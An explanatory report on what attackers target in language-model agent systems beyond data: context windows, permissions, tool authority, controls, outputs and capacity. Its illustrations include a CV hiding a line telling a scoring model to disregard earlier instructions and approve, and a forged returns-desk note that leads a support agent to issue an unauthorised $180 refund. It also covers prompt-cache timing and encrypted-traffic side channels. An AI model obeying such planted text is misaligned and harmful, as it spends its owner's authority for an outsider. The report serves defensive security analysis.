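# What Attackers Target Besides Data in Systems Run by Language Models: Context, Permissions, Tools, Controls and Outputs

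## What is a protected asset, and what changes when a language model runs the system?

In computer security, an asset is anything whose loss, alteration or misuse would harm a system's owner or users. Engineers usually list the assets before choosing protections, and for most software the list is mostly data, such as customer records, passwords and payment details. The list gets longer when a language model, a program trained to continue text, decides what the system does. Companies connect these models to mailboxes, databases and payment services to create agents. An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act through tools over several steps. An outsider who can steer an agent's decisions can cause a loss without stealing any stored data.

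### Assets, threats and impact

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an asset as "an item of value" in its 2022 guide *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems*. Data and information make up only one of the guide's six classes of assets. The others are physical resources and infrastructure, people, intellectual property, intangibles such as reputation and trust, and system capability, meaning the services a system provides. A capability counts as protected when the system delivers "only the authorized and intended capability" and produces only authorized and intended outcomes. By that test, a payment service that pays the wrong person has suffered a loss even if all its records stay accurate and private.

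NIST has no single definition of an asset, a threat or a vulnerability. The *asset* entry in its online *Glossary* collects nine definitions from different publications, including "anything that can be transferred". NIST warns readers not to treat the glossary's definitions as "official" or "preferred", except for some taken directly from laws and directives. The 2022 guide has short definitions of the other two terms. A threat is a "potential cause of unacceptable asset loss" and of the consequences that follow, according to NIST's *threat* entry. Many other definitions in that entry describe harm through "unauthorized access, destruction, disclosure, modification of information, and/or denial of service". These focus heavily on information, while the 2022 definition covers whatever the owner values. A vulnerability is "a weakness that can be exploited or triggered to produce an adverse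 effect", according to NIST's *vulnerability* entry. If a shopkeeper leaves the till unlocked, the cash is the asset, the unlocked drawer is the vulnerability, and the chance that a thief will reach into it is the threat.

An impact is different from the event that causes it. In one of NIST's examples, the event is the theft of instructions for a machining method unique to one company, and the impact is the market share the company then loses. A flat tyre on a vehicle that nobody plans to drive is a loss with no consequence. A security impact is, more narrowly, a concrete harm that crosses a boundary someone was entitled to rely on, such as a payment made without the shop's approval when only the shop had the right to approve it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several US universities and other organisations, similarly argues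 that if the system blocks an agent's forbidden action before it takes effect, no security violation has occurred, however badly the model behaved.

Security textbooks sort harms by three properties. *Data Integrity*, a NIST practice guide (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), defines them in NIST's standard wording. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure". Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", and availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". All three definitions concern information, which suited systems whose main job was to store and deliver it.

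These definitions fit an agent less well, and some writers have broadened them. NIST's *integrity* entry already includes a broader one, the "quality of being complete and unaltered", which could apply to a configuration or a command as easily as to a record. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) extends integrity to the model's behaviour, the details it fills in when it uses a tool, its outputs, its logs and its stored memories. It also adds new objectives to the classic three. One of them, "agency control", requires that the model cannot go beyond what the user intended, what its tools permit or what the organisation's policy allows. There are also lists of assets for AI systems. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), for example, sets out eight types.

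### One step of an agent

In an invented example, a shop hands its customer e-mail to an agent, the support assistant, which handles 500 messages a day. The assistant looks up orders in the shop's database and may refund up to $200 per ticket (one customer's case). It keeps notes in a memory file that carries over from one ticket to the next. A settings file holds its limits, and a log records what it did. If every message opened a new ticket and every ticket ended in the largest refund, the assistant could pay out $100,000 in a day. The shop is the user because it sets the task, and the customers are outsiders.

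The model does none of this alone. Around it runs the harness, which is ordinary software that prepares what the model reads and carries out what the model requests. One step goes like this:

1. The harness assembles the context window, which is all the text given to the model for one response. For the support assistant that means the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, including the refund policy), descriptions of the available tools, the task, notes from the memory file and the customer's e-mail.
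2. The model reads the whole window and writes something. It may write a finished reply, or it may write a tool call, a structured request such as "look up order 4417".
3. The harness executes the tool call. Here text turns into an event: a database query runs, an e-mail leaves or money moves.
4. The harness puts the result into the context window, and the next step begins.

The division of labour in the second and third steps matters for security because the model only produces text, and harm starts when the harness acts on that text. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), which describes one such harness, separates the "action proposals" that a model generates from the execution that the host software authorizes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the set of interfaces where a request reaches files, commands, the network or stored state the "action boundary".

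The harness repeats the first step on every pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how harnesses choose the context window's contents each time from retrieved documents, tool results and memory, sometimes condensing a long result to save room. In the typical allocation it gives, the system prompt takes up 10 to 15 per cent of the window, so most of the model's input comes from sources other than the developer's standing instructions.

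*RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to withstand manipulation, describes the loop formally. Before turn *j*, the model receives a context *c<sub>j</sub>* containing everything so far: the system prompt, the list of tools, the user's request *u*, and each earlier action with the observation *o* that came back. A sentence that enters as an observation at turn 2 is normally still in the context at turn 5, unless the harness has cut or condensed it. The episode moves the outside world from a starting state *s*<sub>0</sub> to a final state *s<sub>J</sub>*, and succeeds if a check *G<sub>u</sub>*(*s<sub>J</sub>*) confirms that the agent fulfilled the request. An agent could pass such a check while also doing something nobody requested, so completed tasks are weak evidence that no attack took place.

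### Why instructions and data share one stream

The context window combines text from the developer, the user and tools. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the harness converts the whole conversation into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model works with, before the model receives it. Only special markers in the sequence show where the developer's text ends, where the user's begins and which passages came from a tool. The model processes a line from a stranger's e-mail with the same computation as a line from the system prompt, and it is likely to follow an instruction from either.

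Databases once had a related problem, and programmers found a clean way out. The support assistant's own order lookup can serve as the illustration. A programmer writes the query in advance, with a placeholder where the customer's address belongs:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?`

The program then sends the address separately. The query's structure is fixed before the address fills the placeholder, so the engine can only compare the address with the ones in the table. If a customer types a command into the address field, the engine looks for an order with that text as its address and finds none. Programs that instead paste the address into the text of the query allow SQL injection, an attack named after the query language. Sending the address separately, in what is called a parameterised query or prepared statement, prevents this attack. Processors enforce a similar rule when they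 refuse to run code from regions of memory marked as data.

A language model has no placeholder of this kind. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that "there is only ever 'next token'". The model predicts a likely continuation of all the text so far, and that computation has no separate categories for instructions and data. He thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced engineers to expect a complete fix that may never come. Developers can label a passage as data and train a model to give such passages less weight. Both measures only change the probabilities of what the model writes next, while a parameterised query removes the possibility that data will be run as an instruction.

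Attackers use prompt injection to exploit this gap. They place text where the model will read it, so that the model follows their instructions instead of the user's. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result. The attacker then needs no access to the system beyond the ability to write something it will later read. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, the attempt to make a model break its safety rules, although an attacker may use one to achieve the other. David C gives an example of indirect injection against a recruitment tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the application. The tool reads the line along with the rest of the CV, and text submitted as data operates as a command.

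Telling the model to ignore every instruction in outside text would make many agents useless. *RAISED* gives the example of a website that asks the visitor to enter a confirmation code from an e-mail. An agent that refused on principle could not finish the job. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on defending agents, observes that users also leave decisions open, such as which bill to pay or which message to send, and expect the agent to settle them from what it reads. The problem is even clearer for the support assistant, which exists to act on customers' requests, such as a request for a refund.

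A harmful passage also doesn't have to look like a command. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) disputes the common description of prompt injection as instructions hidden in data, using pairs of e-mails as evidence. The e-mails in each pair had the same professional body and differed in one clause, and neither contained the stock phrases about ignoring earlier instructions. Injection-detection software could barely tell them apart, scoring between 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. One version was harmful because of its meaning in that situation, which a filter looking for suspicious wording will miss. The definition based on whose ends the text serves withstands this objection better than one based on grammar.

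### A refund with no leak

Suppose a customer buys a coffee grinder for $180, receives it in working order, and wants a refund without returning it. He emails the shop to request the refund and includes a sentence, worded like a note from the shop's returns desk, saying that the grinder has been returned and the refund is due.

The harness assembles the context window with the refund policy near the top and the e-mail further down. The policy allows a refund once the returns desk has confirmed a return. The model writes a tool call to look up the order, and the harness runs it. The result shows that the order cost $180 and was delivered, with no return on file. The context window now contains both this record and the planted sentence. The markers show that the sentence arrived inside an e-mail, but how much weight that carries depends entirely on the model. A careful model may notice the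 contradiction and decline the refund. If the model instead treats the sentence as the returns desk's confirmation and the order record as out of date, it writes a tool call for a $180 refund. The harness checks that the order is real and the amount is below $200, then sends the money. The model writes a polite confirmation to the customer, and the refund looks like any other in the log.

The customer saw only his own order, so confidentiality was preserved, and the system stayed available. It is less clear whether integrity was violated. The new entry in the shop's accounts is arguably an improper modification of information, but it accurately records a $180 refund made through an account with permission to issue it. The loss is easier to see in terms of system capability, because the refund service produced an outcome that the shop did not intend and that lost it $180.

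NIST's 2022 guide distinguishes design intent, what the designers built the system to do, from user intent, what the user expects of it. It counts a loss when the system satisfies design intent but fails user intent, as when an attack takes control of a vehicle away from its driver. The refund tool, too, worked exactly as its designers meant it to. The guide also notes that attackers try to do things they aren't authorized to do, "even if that behavior or outcome is authorized for some other entity". A customer who had really sent back a grinder would rightly have received the same $180 through the same tool call. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its own authority on an outsider's behalf.

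The limit keeps the amount in this example small. But the limit applies to each ticket separately, and repeating the same sentence in an e-mail about another order opens another ticket.

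## Which things other than data belong on the list of assets?

The shop lost $180 on the coffee grinder although nobody stole or altered its records, so it would have had no reason to worry if its list of assets had contained only data. Several published lists include other assets, but they differ on which ones to add, largely because they start from different parts of an AI system.

### Five published lists

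In 2025, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel listed eight types of asset, covering a model's life from the collection of its training data to its daily use. They are inputs, outputs, output details (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), hyperparameters (the settings for its design and training), validation or monitoring criteria, and validation or monitoring results. The contents of the context window are inputs, including the descriptions of the tools the model may call. Tool calls are outputs, as are sentences and error messages. None of the eight types covers permissions. Monitoring criteria are the closest to a control mechanism, but the examples printed under that heading are the same five that appear under inputs, apparently because of an editing mistake.

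The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes an open guide called the AI Exchange. The guide's *General controls* lists twelve assets, most of which also concern building a model: training, validation and test data, the model and its hyperparameters, documentation, and data or models from outside suppliers. For a running system, it lists the model's input and output, the documents and system prompts that software inserts into the input, and "intended model behaviour".

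That last entry is unusual because nobody can copy or delete a behaviour, but including it lets the list cover the grinder refund. The threat matrix in OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* accordingly puts prompt injection under the integrity of model behaviour. The guide covers only assets specific to AI and refers readers elsewhere for the rest, which may be why it discusses permissions as something to restrict and doesn't list them as an asset.

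Three papers from 2026 start from a running agent instead. Li (2026), in *OpenClaw PRISM*, describes a security layer for OpenClaw, a gateway through which agents receive messages and use tools. Li names five classes of asset:

- hidden control context, such as system prompts
- tool execution privilege, meaning the ability to call tools, reach network destinations or otherwise have effects beyond text
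- local configuration and control state
- secrets, such as passwords and access tokens
- security telemetry, which includes audit records and the policy settings that operators adjust.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) covers long-running agents that can write their own tools. Its longer list of assets includes files, shell command execution, memory and prompt context, credentials, model calls, finite resource budgets, and the records needed to explain or recover an operation. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a gateway that compares each tool call with the user's request. Besides application data, it lists write effects (such as creating, deleting or exporting records), the boundaries between customers' workspaces, records of user intent and session policy, audit trails, and several kinds of capacity.

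The table sorts the entries under six headings. The sorting is approximate, and it leaves out the entries for training and stored data.

| | Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues | OWASP AI Exchange | Li | Zhang | Zhu and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Inputs, including tool descriptions | Model input, inserted documents and system prompts | Hidden control context | Prompt context, memory | None |
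| Permissions | None | None | Tool execution privilege, secrets | Shell execution, credentials | Write effects, workspace boundaries |
| Tool authority | Tool actions, as outputs | Part of intended model behaviour | Part of tool execution privilege | None | None |
| Control mechanisms | Monitoring criteria and results | None | Control state, audit records, policy | Durable records | Session policy, audit trails |
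| Outputs | Text, error messages | Model output | None | None | None |
| Capacity | None | None | None | Model calls, resource budgets | Budget, rate limits, review time |

The three agent papers explicitly list execution privilege, policy state and audit records as assets, which the two broader lists barely cover or omit. None of the three lists the correctness of what the agent tells people. Microsoft's threat modelling advice does include it, among assets that range from users' trust in a system's outputs to the integrity of an agent's actions.

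*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from NIST, covers how organisations manage AI systems. According to the National Law Review, the draft urges organisations to keep inventories of models, agents, access keys and datasets, and of the integrations and permissions that connect AI to other systems.

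No list has a separate entry for the choice of which tool to call, although two of the papers give good reasons for one. Zhu and Wang describe an account that may both read and export records because the organisation needs both at different times. If a user asks for a summary and the agent exports the whole collection, the account has permission for the export, but the user's request doesn't justify it. Zhang separates the actions a model can see from those it has authority to perform, so an agent that writes itself a new tool gains no new rights. Either the account's permissions or the agent's choice of tool can therefore be wrong while the other is right.

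### How Intel's method traces harm

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use a method that records how far an attacker can read or change each asset, to show how damage to one asset reaches another, which a list alone can't do. They call these degrees of control "capabilities"; this report uses the term "attacker access levels".

Four levels of reading replace the single idea of confidentiality. An attacker who can *inspect* an asset can read all of it, and one who can *partially inspect* it can read some of it. One who can *indirectly inspect* an asset can infer something about it from its effects, such as a model's design from how long the model takes to answer. One who can only *monitor* an asset can see whether and how often the system uses it.

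Integrity is also divided into four levels. An attacker who can *make arbitrary changes* can rewrite any part of the asset. One who can *make limited changes* can alter only a portion, or must keep the changes small enough to escape notice. One who can *influence* an asset alters it indirectly, usually by changing something it depends on. One who can *contribute* can add material to the asset but can't read what is already there. For example, anyone who e-mails the support assistant can contribute to its context window. Availability is not divided into levels, because an attacker either can withhold the asset or can't.

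The method assumes that higher levels include the lower ones, so an attacker who can make arbitrary changes to an asset is assumed to be able to read, influence and delete it too. This assumption is deliberately cautious, and engineers may rule out an implied level that doesn't apply to their system.

An attacker who controls a component of an asset also gains control over the whole asset, and one who controls an asset gains some control over the assets that depend on it. In both cases, the added control is typically weaker. For example, an attacker who can rewrite a model's input can influence its output, and one who can rewrite the training data can influence the model. If one agent's output becomes another agent's input, the attacker can influence the second agent too.

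The analysis itself runs as follows:

1. For each stage of the system's life, engineers list the assets present and record the access level that each known weakness would give an attacker.
2. For components from outside, such as a ready-made model, they write down the access levels an attacker may already have had, and justify those assumptions from the supplier's reputation or from records of the component's origin.
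3. Separately, they break each known attack into the assets it requires and the minimum access level over each.
4. They compare the two. An attack is possible if some combination of weaknesses and assumptions meets all its requirements.
5. They choose protections, which need not sit at the original weakness.

One of the paper's examples is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes an image filter accept forbidden pictures. The attacker must be able both to contribute to the training data and, later, to make limited changes to the submitted pictures. The division of labour is useful because a hardware engineer can record that a fault permits brief changes to a model's parameters without knowing which AI attacks this enables. The record also remains usable when someone discovers a new attack.

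The paper's example of a changed tool description is closer to the support assistant's case. Suppose the shop adds a parcel-tracking tool from an outside supplier, and an attacker takes control of the description the supplier publishes. The harness copies that description into every context window. The attacker can change the description however he likes, but he has no access to the customer's e-mail. Under the component rule, he counts as able to contribute to the context window as a whole, because his text now appears there alongside the refund policy and the e-mail.

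The paper goes no further than saying that such an attack hijacks the model's behaviour. Its rule for inputs and outputs assumes an attacker who can change the input arbitrarily, and doesn't say exactly what an attacker achieves by only contributing to it. But an attacker who hijacks the model has at least some influence over its output. Tool calls count as outputs, so he can also influence calls to the refund tool, although he changed only the description of a tool that tracks parcels.

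The method is less useful for analyzing what happens next. It gives the same result for an assistant that may refund $200 and one that may refund $20,000, because none of the eight types covers permissions. The method is meant to supplement ordinary security analysis, where an engineer could record the refund limit, but nothing in the eight types would prompt anyone to do so.

### Six assets and three kinds of harm

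A grid for the support assistant needs rows for what the assistant reads and what it can do. The six headings of the earlier table serve as these rows. Capacity here means the computing, money and staff time that the system uses, along with the model's abilities that these resources make possible.

The columns are disclosure, manipulation and abuse. The first two correspond roughly to Intel's levels of reading and writing. Abuse has no counterpart there because it describes how someone uses an asset, while the access levels describe how far someone can read or change it. In the grinder case, the customer benefited from the assistant's payment rights without seeing or altering them. Availability has no column of its own. Deleting an asset counts as manipulation, and using up a shared resource counts as abuse of capacity.

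| | Disclosure | Manipulation | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Context window** | A reply reveals another customer's details from the memory file. | An e-mail adds a false note from the returns desk. | *Weak.* Hard to separate from manipulation. |
| **Permissions** | *Weak.* Knowing that the assistant can issue refunds does no harm alone. | Someone gives the assistant's account the right to pay suppliers. | The assistant refunds a grinder the customer kept. |
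| **Tool authority** | *Weak.* A customer learns by trial which wording leads to a refund. | The false note turns a refusal into a refund call. | *Empty.* |
| **Control mechanisms** | A customer learns the $200 limit and keeps his claims below it. | Someone raises the limit to $2,000 or deletes log entries. | A customer splits one claim over several tickets, each under the limit. |
| **Outputs** | A reply with order details goes to the wrong person. | A reply gives customers a false address for returns. | A customer uses a genuine confirmation to support a false claim at his bank. |
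| **Capacity** | *Weak.* Knowing that the assistant handles 500 messages a day mainly helps in planning a flood. | *Empty.* | Strangers send long messages that use up the day's computing budget. |

The entry for abuse of the context window is weak because the shop built the assistant to read whatever customers send. A planted sentence arrives through the intended channel but also changes what the model reads, so it fits either column. The cell for tool authority is empty because if a call serves the wrong person when nobody has interfered with the decision to make it, the harm already appears under permissions or outputs. Changing the assistant's capacity means changing a quota, which is already covered under controls.

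Three of the four weak cells concern disclosure, the harm that most data security aims to prevent. Leaking a payment password would be serious, but it is ordinary data theft and needs no new entry. Disclosure of the context window is a stronger cell for this shop because the memory file contains customer details. Whether a system prompt without such details should be kept secret is a separate dispute.

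The capacity row covers more than electricity bills, because Zhu and Wang include the people who check an agent's work. They describe an attacker who submits plausible drafts or requests for confirmation until the reviewers are exhausted or approve things out of habit. If the shop required a person to approve each refund above $50, that person's attention would also be an asset.

### Asset, or only a way to reach one?

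A sceptic could accept every example in the grid and still argue that most of its six rows describe routes to an asset rather than assets. On this view, the shop values its money, its customers' details and its reputation, but not its context window, which an attacker rewrites only to get at the other three.

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this view. AGATE is a gate that checks who authorised a tool call and where its data came from. The paper divides an agent system into three layers: the context the model reads, the harness, and "host assets", which are files, credentials, routing state, processes and external destinations. It judges security by changes to the host assets, so a poisoned document in the context matters if it leads to such a change. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly holds that an action blocked in time is not a violation.

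In Intel's analysis of dependencies, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues define an asset as "a valuable object which requires protection", and accept that some objects have value only because they protect other assets or lead to them. Their example is a store of encrypted personal data, where a thief needs both the data and the key. The key is worthless without the data it unlocks, but few engineers would leave it off the list of assets.

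The grinder refund has the same structure. The customer added a sentence to the context window, and that sentence influenced a tool call, which used a permission to move $180. The shop can stop the attack at any of these steps, but a list containing only the $180 doesn't show them. The same context window also leads to false replies and leaked order details, so an engineer who started from each final loss would have to examine it several times.

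This reply establishes that stepping stones need protection, but not that they have value of their own. The sceptic is right that this difference matters when measuring harm. A shop that counted a damaged context, a misused permission and the missing money as three losses would count the same $180 three times. Companies that grade vulnerability reports have to make a similar distinction.

One test of whether something is an asset is what the shop would have lost if the attacker had stopped there. If the model reads the false note but declines the refund, the shop has lost nothing, so the context window is mostly a route to other assets. The same is true of a tool call that the harness blocks. If the attacker has raised a limit but nobody has exploited it yet, the shop only has to find the change and reverse it.

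The objection fails for other rows. If the model gives a customer a false address and the customer posts a parcel there, the output itself causes the loss. A flood of messages costs money as soon as the model processes it. A deleted log can leave the shop unable to prove to its bank what happened, even if no other harm occurred. The objection partly holds for permissions. An unused right to issue refunds is only a means, but a refund to the wrong person is already a loss of system capability in NIST's sense.

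AGATE also looks beyond final effects. Zhang and colleagues list nine categories of harm, two of which explicitly treat the defence's own state and the agent's persistent memory as assets. Both matter mainly because of what an attacker could do next. The memory category covers writes that carry an attacker's influence into later sessions, so it applies before anything goes wrong in those sessions.

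### The model itself

Intel's and OWASP's lists both include the model as an asset to protect. Training a large model can cost millions of dollars, and according to the OWASP AI Exchange, an attacker who obtains a copy can prepare attacks on the model without anyone noticing. The agent papers of 2026 instead treat the model as something the rest of the system needs protection from.

Jin and colleagues, who describe the Agentao harness, treat the model as "an unreliable decision-making component" rather than a malicious one. Attackers may manipulate it, and it may also misunderstand a policy on its own. They don't assume that natural-language instructions form a reliable security boundary, so a $200 limit on refunds would need a check in the harness, not just a sentence in the system prompt.

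AGATE applies the same principle to approvals. If the model's output includes a claim that a manager has approved a payment, the gate ignores it and checks for an approval event from the host software. In one test, Zhang and colleagues found that 40 of 47 direct instructions led to a tool call. They warn that this is not a general failure rate for models, but it illustrates their narrower point that a model's tool call is poor evidence that anyone authorised the action.

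Much of the apparent conflict comes from the word "model", which can mean either a file of parameters or the decisions that file produces. An organisation can guard the file against theft and still check every decision. The OWASP AI Exchange takes both positions, listing the model as an asset and telling engineers to build security features outside it.

It is harder to agree on whether "intended model behaviour" belongs on the list. One reason to include it is that a successful prompt injection damages it. But no owner can write down what a model should do in response to every possible e-mail, and without such a description it is hard to tell when the asset has been harmed. If the model is unreliable, its ordinary mistakes also damage the asset, which would make a security team responsible for errors that no attacker caused.

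Zhu and Wang avoid part of this difficulty by defining intent as the enforceable content of a request rather than what the user privately had in mind. Their gateway turns each request into a short-lived record of the actions it covers and compares every proposed tool call with that record. The record can be wrong, but software can check a call against it, which is also why the grid has a row for tool authority but not for behaviour in general.

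The table has no row for model parameters because the shop rents its model. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, the supplier operates a rented model, while the customer remains responsible for its own application, prompts, retrieved data, identities, tool permissions, output handling and monitoring. A shop that ran its own copy of the model would need a seventh row for the parameters.

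## What can an attacker gain by reading the context window?

The support assistant's memory file contains customers' names, addresses and order histories, which are worth stealing. The rest of the context window may also help an attacker, even if it doesn't identify anyone.

Leaked credentials do the most damage. A developer may paste a database password into the system prompt so that the model can use a tool. Anyone who gets the model to repeat its instructions can copy the password and log in to the database directly, bypassing the model's refusals and the harness's checks.

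An attacker can learn a system's limits from business rules in the context window. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in its list of ten risks for applications built on language models, describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot prompt mentions a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. OWASP warns that attackers who learn the figure could get around the limit. They could do so only if the bank doesn't enforce the limit outside the prompt, but anyone who reads the figure can stay just below it, as with the support assistant's $200 limit.

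Filter criteria help an attacker in the same way. If the prompt tells the model to flag a customer's third refund in a month, a dishonest customer who reads the rule can stop at two. Tool descriptions list each tool's name and expected arguments. If the refund tool requires a reference number from the returns desk, the customer with the coffee grinder knows to include one in his false note. OWASP adds that a prompt naming the type of database behind a tool helps an attacker prepare SQL injection, and that a description of the administrator's role shows which account is worth taking over.

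The window may also contain other people's text, such as an earlier customer's complaint. An attacker who learns the details of an order from it can pose as the buyer and ask the shop to send the parcel elsewhere. The model can leak this text in an ordinary reply, or inside a web address that the recipient's software loads automatically.

### Should a system prompt be secret?

Security specialists disagree about whether the system prompt needs to be secret. Li counts hidden control context as an asset and says untrusted content should neither expose nor override it. OpenClaw PRISM's scanner treats an attempt to extract the system prompt as a sign of attack.

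In a 2024 version of its severity table for AI systems, Microsoft puts extracting the system prompt out of scope, however confidential the prompt is. It accepts reports about extracting another user's input, which it rates as important if the input is confidential. The table includes no reason for the difference, but a likely one is that the other user was entitled to privacy, while the developer chose to put the system prompt into a model that strangers can use.

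OWASP says that the system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control. Attackers can work out most of an application's rules by using it and watching what it refuses, even if they never see the exact wording. OWASP also argues that the leak is rarely the underlying fault. The developer should not have stored a password in the prompt, for example, or relied on the model to enforce a rule that attackers could break after reading it.

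These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Li's category covers both reading the prompt and overriding it, while OWASP's argument concerns only reading it. A shop can publish its refund policy on its website and still need to stop strangers from overriding the copy its assistant reads. Li also lists passwords and access tokens as a separate asset, so protecting them doesn't depend on keeping the whole prompt secret.

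The harm from a leaked prompt depends on what the prompt contains. Suppose the shop's prompt only describes behaviour, setting out the returns policy and telling the assistant to apologise for late parcels. If it leaks, a rival can copy the wording and an attacker can skip some experimenting. The leak gives nobody access to anything, though the shop may still have a commercial reason to keep the prompt private.

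If the prompt contains the access key for the payment service, a leak is as serious as any other credential theft. The shop has to replace the key and keep the new one in the harness, which can add it to a tool call after the model has written the call. If the $200 limit exists only in the prompt, keeping the prompt secret offers little protection, because a customer who has never seen it can still ask for $900. The harness should enforce the limit whether or not the prompt leaks.

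A rule for spotting fraud is harder to classify. Even if the harness enforces the rule about third refunds perfectly, the rule will catch fewer people once customers know about it. But the model doesn't need to know the rule, so the shop can leave it out of the prompt. Customers may still discover it by trial and error, but that takes time and leaves a record in the log.

### Keeping other people's records out

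The shop can't treat other customers' details as public, so it has to decide where to protect them. It could let the order lookup return all of the week's orders and tell the model to discuss only the sender's own. Or the harness could add the sender's verified identity to the database query, so that it returns only his orders.

If the context window contains other customers' orders, their privacy depends on what the model writes each time. OWASP says that training a model to withhold something doesn't guarantee that it always will, and that authorization checks must happen outside the model. Suppose the model keeps the orders private in 99 per cent of attempts to extract them. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 e-mails has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). If the window contains no other customer's orders, further attempts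 don't improve the attacker's chances.

Checking the reply before sending it is also weaker than filtering the records. Software can search a reply for another customer's order number, but it may miss the same information in a paraphrase or a translation. A model can also reveal something without naming anyone. If a customer asks whether his neighbour has ordered a grinder too, an evasive answer may be enough for him to infer that the neighbour has.

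The filter has to use the customer's rights, because the assistant's own account can read every order. It also needs proof of identity beyond what the customer writes, such as a login, because a sender can forge the address on an e-mail. The memory file needs the same filter, so each note must name the customer it concerns. Filtering can't stop a stranger's planted text from making the assistant send a customer's own order details elsewhere, because the filter correctly lets the assistant read those details for that customer.

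### Response times that reveal a shared cache

Filtering also doesn't affect the traces that a context window leaves on the model provider's servers. Before a model writes anything, it computes intermediate results for the tokens it has read. Many providers store these results for a while and reuse them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. This prompt caching makes answers cheaper and usually faster to start. If customers share a cache, an attacker can test a guess about what someone else has sent. He submits the guessed text, and if the answer starts unusually quickly, another customer has probably sent a text with the same beginning.

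Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, looked for shared caches at 17 providers in September and October 2024. In the main test, one account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt with the same first 95 per cent and a different ending. The researchers compared 250 response times for the second kind of prompt with 250 for completely new prompts. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their users. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, such as ending cache sharing between organisations.

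This kind of test confirms text the attacker already has. Gu and colleagues could not find a practical way to read unknown prompts with it. A single wrong token ends the match. Every guess also enters the cache, so a later fast response may only reflect the attacker's own earlier request.

Guessing is easier when most of the prompt is predictable. *CacheSolidarity* (2026), a paper on a defence against these leaks, describes prompts built from a template, where the attacker only has to guess fields such as the customer's name. A leaked system prompt can therefore be more useful than OWASP's argument suggests. If the cache is shared, the leaked prompt gives the attacker the exact opening text he needs to test guesses about the customer text that follows.

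Cache sharing between accounts can also return through an intermediary. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no sharing between accounts that contacted them directly. But accounts that went through OpenRouter did share caches at all three providers, with a hit rate of 100 per cent at Groq but only 4.8 per cent at OpenAI. OpenRouter forwards its customers' requests to many providers and uses its own credentials by default, so a provider sees all of these customers as one organisation. Customers who supplied their own provider keys were separated again. OpenRouter acknowledged the report, but Fahey mentions no fix.

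Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, studied relays more closely with a sequence of four requests. Customer A sends a long random text, customer B sends the same text, A repeats it, and B sends something unrelated. For each request, the provider reports how many input tokens came from its cache. The researchers ran five open-source relays with a shared OpenAI credential, and all five produced counts of 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0. B's first request had reused the cache entry created by A's first request. None of the five relays gave customers separate provider credentials by default. On OpenRouter, the researchers found that requests from one account reused another account's cache entries for 12 of 28 heavily used models. One model tested negative, and the other 15 were inconclusive or untested.

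On one commercial relay, Sun and colleagues also recovered a text that their software didn't know in advance. The text was eight words long, with each word chosen from a known list of four, and recovering it took 258 requests, including control requests. With 2,048 possible words at each position, the same procedure would need 98,370 requests. They found no stable commercial setting in which they could recover arbitrary text.

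*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows why providers can't protect a shared cache simply by delaying fast answers so that they look slow. When the server skips work for one request, every request waiting behind it finishes earlier. An attacker can surround a guess with short requests and time those instead. In tests on two common types of server software, this attack worked even when the server disguised the response to the guess itself. The rate of correct detections exceeded the rate of false alarms by 96 to 99 percentage points.

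Sun and Xiao recommend a separate cache for each group of users that needs isolation. Full separation is expensive because many agents begin with the same long public instructions, and the provider would have to process them again for each customer. Sun and colleagues propose sharing only those instructions and separating everything after them. In their simulation, this raised costs by 1.7 to 2.5 per cent, while full separation more than doubled them.

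### Topics that show through encryption

An eavesdropper on the network can learn something about a conversation without an account on the chat service. These services usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words, but an internet provider or the operator of a café's Wi-Fi can still see the size and arrival time of each piece.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether these patterns reveal what a user asked about. They sent 28 models 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering, repeating each one up to 100 times, and about 11,700 questions on other subjects. They then trained software to recognise the money-laundering conversations from sizes and timings alone. On a measure that rewards finding the target conversations without raising false alarms, the software scored above 97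 per cent for 17 of the models and 71 per cent for the most resistant one.

Such questions would be much rarer in real traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or also estimated the results for one target conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations with no false alarms. A government looking for people who ask about political dissent wouldn't need to find all of them. The projection extrapolates from an experiment that covered only single questions on one topic.

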